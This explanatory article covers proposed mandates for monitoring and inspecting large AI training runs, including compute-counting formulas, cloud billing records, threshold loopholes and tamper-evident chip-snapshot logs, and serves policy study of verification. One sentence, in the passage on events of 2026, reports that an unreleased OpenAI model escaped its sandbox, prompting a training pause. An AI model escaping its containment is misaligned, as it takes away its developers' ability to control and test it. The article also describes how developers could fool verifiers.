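# Instrumentation and inspection mandates for large AI training runs

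## What a training run is and what a monitoring mandate would contain

Instrumentation and inspection mandates are legal duties that would let an outside authority check how companies train large AI models. An instrumentation mandate requires a company to install and maintain specified measuring devices or logging software. An inspection mandate requires it to let a qualified outsider examine equipment, records or people. Both apply to a training run, meaning one continuous effort to set a model's parameters by processing data on many chips, together with the later training stages that build on it. The duty falls on the operator, which controls the hardware and may be the model's developer or a cloud company that rents machines to the developer. The verifier is the regulator, inspector or foreign state that does the checking.

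*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early and detailed technical version of the idea, in which chips occasionally record the model held in their memory and inspectors compare a sample of those records with the developer's own account. Company leaders have since taken up parts of the agenda. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026 by the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace across the frontier. Amodei's outline relies mostly on tests and on people inside the company, whereas Shavit's relies on hardware, and a mandate could use both.

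### How training works

A large model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Software passes a batch of data, usually text, through the model, which predicts what comes next at each point. The software measures the error between the predictions and the real text, then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced it. It applies all those changes at once and moves to the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times.

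A single machine would take too long to do the arithmetic, so developers divide it among GPUs, the chips used to train most large models. Each GPU takes a share of the data or of the model, and the chips regularly exchange results to keep their parameters consistent. Engineers count the individual arithmetic steps as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total for a model is its training compute. Chips run below their theoretical peak speed because they wait for data and for one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Running a finished or partly trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it often uses the same hardware as training.

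The first and usually longest part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). What counts as large changes quickly. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs of that size each month, with each taking little more than a day of the whole site's capacity. Developers have used the extra capacity more for bigger runs than for shorter ones, but Epoch AI, the research institute that published Lee's figures, estimates that a run is not worth continuing beyond about nine months.

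### The stages of a run

Long before any data reaches a model, someone has to build or lease a data centre, secure its power supply and buy the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The developer then plans the run, choosing the data, the size of the model and the compute budget, typically after smaller trial runs. A verifier who learns of a run at this point can still influence whether and how it starts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its makers intend). Amodei's outline would require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model.

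Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge from a very large dataset. Post-training then adapts it, partly with chosen examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Reinforcement learning therefore mixes inference into training, because the model must generate the attempts that are scored. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, while recent gains come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

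*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, documents a whole run on a much smaller scale. The run trained a model with 32 billion parameters over about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pre-training and its extensions took about 47 days; the initial phase ran for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then for 35 days on all 1,024. Post-training took about nine days. For one step, the team ran four versions side by side, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, to find the best learning rate, which governs how large a correction each update makes. Anyone drafting a mandate would have to decide whether the three discarded versions count towards the run. Another step needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the 56 days would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the training method.

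Developers test models throughout post-training, then use them internally before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three phases (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Outsiders know least about internal deployment. Release can mean giving access through a website or programming interface, or publishing the weights. Shavit pointed out that once weights are in circulation, people can copy them undetected.

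Events in 2026 drew attention to the period before a model's release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the pause to early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. It added that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability, a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

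### Reasons for and against mandates

Advocates of monitoring first point to the size of training runs. Frontier models need a great deal of hardware, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the compute used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Rahman (2026) observed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the largest sites draw too much power and cover too much ground to escape grid monitoring and satellite images. The industry is also concentrated, since TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips and only a small number of companies can afford frontier training. Finally, harm can occur while a model is still in training or internal use, before a rule that takes effect at release would apply.

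Critics object to the overhead of monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, although that system examines the model's activity at every token, which is much more demanding than reading a power meter. Critics also worry that sensors and inspectors that reveal enough to prove compliance may reveal trade secrets or strategically sensitive facts. Compute is a weak proxy for danger, because any fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary models over time (Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030) and developers can avoid it by spreading a run over many small sites. The burden may also protect incumbents; eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argued that the 20% overhead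 would raise the barrier to entry.

### The six links of a mandate

A working mandate has six linked parts. The first is the quantity that the law counts, with a threshold at which duties start. Total training compute is the usual candidate, but Shavit also listed properties of the training data, the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning, scores on agreed tests, and combinations of these. The second part is an instrument that measures the quantity. It may be a separate device, such as a power meter, or it may be telemetry, the readings of power draw, temperature and memory use that the hardware generates about itself. An instrument can miss forbidden activity, and it can also raise a false alarm when only permitted work is running.

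The readings go into a log. The operator can make later tampering detectable by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. If anyone alters the record afterwards, it no longer matches the code. The operator then reports some part of the log to an authority at a set time. An inspector checks the report against the log, the equipment or staff accounts, and may need accreditation, which is formal recognition by a higher body that an inspecting organisation is competent and independent. A fault can lead to an order to correct it, a fine, or a halt to the run.

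The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, a bill before the US Congress, has the general form of a monitoring mandate, although it covers energy, water and pollution rather than the content of training. It would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Its 2024 predecessor made participation voluntary and had no threshold or penalties.

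Suppose that Congress kept the bill's threshold, timetable and penalty but used power readings to find large training runs. *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (Saxena, 2026) mentions a data centre under construction near Los Angeles with 49.5 megawatts of secured power. A 50-megawatt threshold would miss a site of that size, whatever the developer's reasons for choosing it. At a larger site, the meter might be too slow, since the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) needs at least two readings a second. Even with a fast enough meter, an operator could edit the log if it were stored in ordinary files. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage to address a similar weakness in records of what AI agents do during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

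Even if the log is reliable, the report could come too late, because a run as long as Olmo 3's could start, finish and lead to a release months before an annual filing is due. The inspector might also have too little evidence. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, so someone has to see job records or question staff as well. The bill allows a penalty only when a report is six months overdue, and it names no dollar amount. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could treat a small fine as a routine expense, even if the other five links all worked.

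### Three relationships, three standards of proof

How strong each link must be depends on who is checking whom. The easiest case is a regulator checking a company that mostly cooperates. The likely faults are carelessness, optimism and selective disclosure. Besides using technical monitoring, the regulator can demand documents, question employees and impose civil or criminal penalties. Governments already make firms keep records of financial transactions on this basis. Forgery is also hard to organise in a large company, because each additional accomplice might report it. Ordinary records, spot checks and tamper-evident logs may be enough, and the regulator can require more confidence when the stakes are higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers.

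A cloud company owns the machines its customers use and knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long, because it has to bill them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes even more detailed records for inference, where large vendors already count the units of text that enter and leave a model with each request. Those records are much better evidence of how much a model is used than of what it is used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlined a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before granting access to large-scale computing. The board also noted that developers could get around such controls by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. The cloud company would have a conflict of interest, because it would be policing its own paying customers,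 and a developer that trains in its own data centres has no cloud company to confirm the notification.

Rival states need the strongest proof, because neither can subpoena the other's engineers and each may have skilled hackers working to defeat the instruments. Shavit modelled the party under inspection as a "covert adversary", one that will break a rule if it can still appear compliant. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the verifier two tasks. The first is to confirm that the other state's declared uses of large-scale computing are what it claims, and the second is to confirm that it has no undeclared ones, in known data centres or hidden ones. An audit of a single cooperative company involves little of the second task. Old hardware makes that task harder, because by 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without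 the security features that Shavit's design requires, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

Much of the disagreement about whether monitoring is feasible comes from confusing these cases. A domestic regulator may be well served by instruments that a foreign intelligence service could defeat, and by logs that may be of little use to a rival government. Baker and colleagues judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews could give states some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that states could probably circumvent the technical methods until research had advanced substantially. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to produce hardware that could verify claims between rival states. Some experts thought it could be produced at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

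## What can be counted at each stage, and how precisely

No single meter records how much computing went into a model. A regulator, cloud company or rival state that needs the figure would have to assemble it from records that different organisations create at different times. The table lists those records in order, from the building of a data centre to the finished model.

| Stage | Observable quantity | Who holds the record | What it shows | What it cannot show |
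|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Grid connection, in megawatts | Electricity company, site owner | The most hardware the site can run | What the hardware does |
| Hardware | Chips delivered, by type | Chip maker, seller, buyer | The site's peak speed | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Planning | Planned parameters and amount of training text | Developer | A forecast of training compute | Whether the developer will keep to the plan |
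| Pre-training | GPU-hours | Cloud company, or the developer in its own data centre | An upper limit on training compute | Whether the hours went into one run or several |
| Pre-training | Utilisation | Developer, some cloud companies | How much arithmetic the GPU-hours produced | What the arithmetic was for |
| Pre-training | Network traffic between machines | Data-centre operator | Which machines worked together | Which model they worked on |
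| Pre-training | Checkpoints | Developer | The model's size and its parameters at one moment | How much computing produced them |
| Post-training | GPU-hours spent on training, generating answers and scoring them | Developer, cloud company | An upper limit on the added compute | A clean split between training and inference |
| Testing and internal use | Test results | Developer, outside testers | Abilities that the testers managed to draw out | Abilities they missed; a firm figure for compute |

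Electricity contracts and chip deliveries limit how much computing a site can do, often long before a training run starts. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts infrastructure planning three to twelve months ahead of training. But these limits are weak evidence of how a site is used. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half between them. A regulator that knew where every chip went would still have to find out which ones were training frontier models. Rahman, who studied runs spread over many sites, recommended registering clusters (groups of linked machines) above a set speed or memory size, which would at least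 help the regulator know where to look.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most of the compute in a research budget goes to work other than the final training run. A developer's total GPU-hours therefore overstate the compute used for any one model, so a verifier needs records of which jobs used those hours.

Checkpoints and test results come from the model itself. A checkpoint gives the number of parameters, which one of the two counting methods below requires. Test results provide a rough cross-check, because larger runs tend to produce higher scores. Erben and colleagues suggested investigating any model that does unusually well for its declared compute. Better training data could produce the same pattern even if the declaration is accurate, so a high score justifies little more than further questions.

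### Two formulas for training compute

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation**

The operator's scheduling records give the number of chips and the running time, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed. Nvidia's H100, a GPU used for many large runs in 2024, peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation has to be measured, usually by dividing the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the system processes each second by the number it could process at peak speed. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the normal range for training language models. If the developer's utilisation figure refers to the 8-bit peak and an inspector multiplies it by the 16-bit peak, the result will be half what it should be.

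The parameter method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic that the model requires:

**training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the software multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards from the error, which takes about four more, two to work out how the parameter should change and two to pass the error back to earlier parts of the model. If a developer freezes some parameters so that they do not change, each of those takes four operations instead of six.

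The formula counts only "active" parameters, the ones that process a given token, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. It leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text. That computation grows with the length of the text, and Erben and colleagues advise a more detailed formula if a run consists mainly of texts longer than about 100,000 tokens.

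### The formulas applied to real and hypothetical runs

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published its figures. The model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

About 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, while most examples had around 8,000. A detailed calculation that allows for this gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, which differs from the shortcut's result by about 6%. Both figures come from the parameter method, so their agreement shows that the shortcut works, but not whether the hardware records would match.

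The hardware method starts from the 16,384 H100s that Meta used. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the cluster performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It would need 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for large runs. This only checks plausibility, because the running time is calculated from the compute total. In a real inspection, the verifier would start from a logged running time.

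Suppose an inspector knows from a reliable log that 16,384 H100s ran for 67 days, but has no utilisation data. If utilisation was in the normal range of 20 to 60%, training compute was between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest estimate is three times the lowest, but the whole range exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The count has to be more precise when a run is closer to the threshold.

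Larger clusters shorten the time available for checking. With 100,000 GPUs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the calculation is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At 20% utilisation the same cluster would take 58 days, and at 60% it would take 19. It would pass 10²⁵ in less than three days at 40%.

Small differences in the inputs can change the estimate considerably. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the estimate seems to assume a slower chip or include a margin. A rule that counts FLOP would have to specify which peak speed from the data sheet to use.

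### How far the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, but the standard deviation suggests that some pairs in their own comparison differed by more.

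Their remedy is to make developers report both figures and to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within about 18% of each. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which makes almost no difference for such a pair.) This is precise enough when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but much less useful against a developer that wants to stay just under one. If a developer declared a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 0.9 × 10²⁵, a verifier could not easily tell that factor-of-two error from ordinary disagreement between methods. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach.

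A more basic weakness of comparing the two numbers is that both come from the developer. If the developer misstates the running time and token count consistently, the estimates will agree. The study acknowledges that comparison cannot detect this kind of fraud unless the authority or a trusted third party has access to the hardware. It suggests a third estimate from energy use, which would help most if the electricity data came from someone other than the developer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the compute rules it reviewed came with an independent technical check on reported figures.

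If a regulator has to choose one method, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count. It is simple, works with any training technique, and reveals less. The parameter method requires details of the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers guard more closely than the number of chips they ran. A cloud company can also confirm much of the hardware count, whereas only the developer knows how many tokens it used.

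The study recommends aggregated logs that give the average number of GPUs taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a hardware component fails about every half hour, so a complete log for each chip would be very large and untidy. Averages lose little accuracy for this purpose. Failures interrupted the Llama 3 run about every three hours but reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

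Hardware counts have drawbacks too. When two processes share a GPU, current tools cannot measure how much of the utilisation comes from each. A law that exempted some kinds of computing would therefore force developers to run exempt work on separate machines, which is partly why Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions. Hardware counts also omit computing done on someone else's hardware, such as when a developer pays to query another company's model during training.

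### When a developer knows that it will cross a threshold

A forecast becomes more reliable as the run approaches. During infrastructure planning, three to twelve months ahead, the developer has an approximate parameter count and knows the maximum compute it could use. One to three months ahead, it has a design and a rough estimate of how much data it will use. Small trial runs two to six weeks before the start show how the design behaves at different sizes and give the first estimates based on measurement.

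Erben and colleagues treat the commitment of resources as the decisive moment, when the developer has fixed the configuration and reserved the cluster but has not yet used most of the compute. The study gives different dates for this moment, from a few days to four weeks before training. The developer can then state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest running times it has planned for, but it can say little about what the model will be able to do.

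The actual crossing comes later and is easy to date from a running log. At 40% utilisation, the Llama cluster would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 days. A developer that misjudged its plans would thus have weeks of readings showing where the total was heading, and would find it hard to claim surprise.

This sequence assumes a run with a beginning and an end. Some developers may move towards updating a model continuously, and then there is no single moment of commitment. The study suggests tying notification to the developer's decision to adopt a training programme that will exceed the threshold within a set period. If one company trains another's model further, the relevant moment would be when it becomes reasonably certain that their combined compute will exceed the threshold, though the second company may not know how much compute the first used.

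### What cloud companies already record

When developers train models on rented machines, the cloud company holds part of the evidence. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six of the companies between October 2023 and February 2024. They found several kinds of records, which differ in how much they reveal and how easily a customer could distort them.

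Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing records, because the cloud company creates them. Cloud companies also monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep their clusters working properly, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer could change those readings by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow it down. Cloud companies normally cannot inspect the code, the training data or the settings of the run, because they design their services to prevent it.

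A company can estimate a customer's total computation from the billing records alone by multiplying chips by peak speed, hours and an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. The customer could have used that computation for one large run, many small ones or serving a finished model to users, so the estimate is an upper limit on any single run. Few customers rent enough hardware for a frontier run, so even a crude upper limit would clear almost all of them without further inquiry.

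Measurements from the machines can narrow the estimate. Counters record how many instructions the chips execute, and traffic patterns indicate which machines were working on the same job. Power readings are of limited use because consumption does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic performed, so a company would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip. Researchers have tested in laboratories whether such readings can distinguish training from inference.

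Cloud records become less informative when a run involves several providers, because each provider sees only its own share and every share may fall below the threshold. A developer may have ordinary commercial reasons to use more than one provider. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, so that a short but very fast job is still noticed. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could probably recognise a divided run if they identified their customers and pooled records of large jobs, though nobody has yet tried this in practice. Pooling would need agreement between governments as well as companies, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to a figure cited by Erben and colleagues.

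### Whether compute still tracks capability

An exact count of compute would be of limited use if compute no longer indicated which models deserve attention. The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the size of a run and how well the resulting model predicts text. This relationship is clear across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues present. It is looser for practical abilities, where compute predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well but performance on any one task poorly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before the model exists, which is impossible with a test score.

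Erben and colleagues replied to a 2024 critique by Hooker, who argued that small models increasingly outperform larger ones and that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific basis. They conceded a good deal but argued that a threshold should serve a narrower purpose, picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. They recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly, and pointed out that EU law lets officials designate a smaller model on other grounds. This is a reasonable defence of using compute to choose whom to inspect. It does not help much with a model that falls below the threshold because its developer found a method that needs less compute, since officials would first have to learn that the model was unusually capable.

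Several of these methods also require a decision about what to count. Under the study's rule, a computation counts if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The second condition is needed for systems like AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language models trained with reinforcement learning also generate answers for their own training, so the computation used to generate those answers counts too.

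Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, mostly falls outside the rule. Erben and colleagues argue that a developer can reuse such data for many models, just as it can reuse human writing, and that nobody can reliably work out how much computing went into it. One developer may keep every answer a model generates, while another keeps one in a hundred. The exclusion is practical, but it leaves this computing uncounted and is in tension with the EU law's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

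Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", creates a similar gap. The rule counts the computing the teacher does while instructing the student, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. A student can therefore acquire abilities from a very large training run that is not counted in its own total. The study lists distillation among the problems it has not solved.

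Discarded experiments do not count either, so Olmo 3's total would leave out its three abandoned learning-rate versions. To reduce paperwork, the study would also let developers omit detailed records of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. But compute can be a poor guide to what a technique achieves. One post-training step for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. It raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

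The reuse of base models is probably the most serious difficulty. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them through cheap post-training, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that comes close to this case. A team at Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for about three weeks. The final run cost less than $450,000. The model's average score on the team's benchmarks, which give much weight to legal work, rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but its coding score fell.

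The additional training took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. That figure excludes the base model's training, which a cumulative count should include, but even the sum might not reach the threshold. The base model, Qwen3.5-397B, is a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, and by the simple formula it would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold by itself.

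The count excludes extra computation done when a model is used, and *Beyond Training* notes that no existing threshold imposes duties on inference. It concludes that compute remains a useful first filter at the training stage but cannot be used to govern what happens to a model afterwards.

### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now uses too much compute to be treated as a minor addition to pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more compute on post-training than went into pre-training the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, which uses an open base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning made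 up 85% of the compute.

Compute thresholds work better in these cases than in the Thomson case, because the developer's gains required a large, countable amount of compute. But a verifier who looked only at pre-training would miss most of the total. Moonshot has the compute records for the base model, and Cursor has the rest.

Chen and colleagues give an unusually complete worked count, applying the hardware formula from the European Commission's guidelines to each block of the run separately. The first stage of reinforcement learning used 208 GPUs for 64 hours, and the second used 224 for about 137 hours. The count also includes another 32 GPUs that ran models to judge the answers throughout both stages. Reinforcement learning and judging together used 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 44% of the compute for the additional training.

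The numbers of chips and hours in this count are firm, but the utilisation is an estimate that the team measured on a smaller model and applied to the larger one. For continued pre-training it found 85%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. For the two stages of reinforcement learning it found 35% and 56%, with margins of 16.5 and 19.3 points, because the tasks varied in length and the chips sometimes waited for scores. Reinforcement learning would have used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP if both values were at the bottom of their margins, and 2.8 × 10²³ if both were at the top.

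Epoch AI assumes much lower utilization, 15 to 35% for pre-training and only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, which is largely inference and so uses the chips less efficiently. With those figures, the same GPUs and hours would give between 0.2 and 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the team's estimate. The team's 85% for continued pre-training is also far above the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal. The team may have measured the share of time the chips were busy, which is usually higher than the share of peak arithmetic they achieved. Public evidence is too sparse to settle the matter, and in a separate article Epoch AI calls the data on how reinforcement learning scales thin.

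The utilisation assumed in an estimate could decide whether a run was lawful. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and, separately, post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Thomson's reinforcement learning alone was twice the post-training limit on Chen and colleagues' figures, but within it on Epoch AI's assumptions. A limit in GPU-hours, adjusted for the chip's peak speed, would remove the need to assume a utilisation, but would penalise developers whose hardware sits idle. Either kind of limit would require a verifier to monitor quite small clusters, since the Thomson team never had more than 368 GPUs.

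## Designs on paper for logs that an inspector can check

A developer that misstated its chip-hours and token counts consistently would satisfy both formulas for training compute. To catch it, an inspector needs a log that the developer cannot rewrite without detection, and a way to test the entries against the computation itself. Researchers have proposed several designs for such a log since 2023. None had been built when it was published, although some components are on sale and laboratories have tested others.

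Most of the designs follow the same procedure. During a run, a device or program collects a small amount of data from the hardware and reduces it to a hash, a short code that serves as a cryptographic commitment. The operator hands over the hash immediately and keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some entries at random. For each one, the operator must produce original data that matches the hash and show that the work it declared would have generated that data.

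### Snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit's design uses the model itself as evidence. Each chip holds a piece of the model. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's worked figures, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies that piece to the operator's storage and records a hash of it. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in an innocent model just beforehand. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can change, or the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

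An inspector can learn very little from one piece of a model on its own. But the piece consists of millions or billions of numbers that depend on the run's exact data, data order and settings, so nobody could arrive at it by chance. The operator therefore has to keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and full checkpoints at intervals. Retraining from a genuine transcript reproduces the recorded piece, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. Once inspectors have confirmed the transcript, they can use it to count the run's total compute, look for forbidden training data or test the finished model.

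Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the first and checks that the result is close enough to the second. Shavit took this idea from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for showing who trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to produce fake transcripts that passed the original test. A regulator would face a harder problem than Jia's team, because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and might be willing to spend more on a fake than it spent on the run.

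Shavit suggested partial defences. Developers would have to start every run from random numbers produced by a known program, so that they could not present one long run as several short ones. They would also commit to their data and settings before training, when they could not yet know what a chip would record. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Committing to data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training, and Shavit left this increasingly important case unresolved.

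Random checks also require a complete list of chips. Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners that would start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips suited to efficient training in 2023. Each owner would record the chip's transfer to the next. Inspectors would check a sampled chip's serial number against the directory and examine the chip for tampering, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features but would find it hard to hide the damage. An operator that did not want inspectors in its data centre could remove the storage from the selected servers and send them to a neutral site.

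The directory would not show what every chip was doing, because firmware, like a power meter, cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Shavit concluded that some chips would need an exemption for now, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator let the verifier monitor.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a share *f* of the chips ran a forbidden job and the inspector checks *n* chips at random. Each check misses the job with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so

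**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1% of the chips took part, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one of them, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. If only 0.1% took part, 300 checks have a 26% chance, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

The formula assumes that the list of chips is complete, that the operator cannot predict or influence the choice, and that a check always recognises a forbidden job. Less reliable checks considerably reduce the chance of detection. If each one recognised the job only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching a 1% share.

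Fleet size does not appear in the formula, but the same share of a larger fleet can do more computing, so the number of checks needed to catch a run of a given size grows roughly in line with the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, for example, 1% is 1,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

Shavit's fuller version of the formula multiplies *f* by the chance that a chip involved in the run has recorded a snapshot of it. An owner of 100,000 H100s who spread a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year would need only 314 chips at full speed, or 0.3% of the fleet. After 30 days, each of those chips would have a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. The verifier would then need about 770 inspections over the year for a 90% chance of finding one. For an owner of ten million chips, the figure is about 77,000. Shavit calculated that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance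 of detection by less than 5%, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, since a snapshot from the first half of a smaller run shows a model still within the limit. A verifier can compensate by setting its target at half the limit. Shavit also estimated how many inspections a worldwide scheme would need if it covered ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate leaves out the staff and computing needed to verify the transcripts.

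### Network taps and a sealed room

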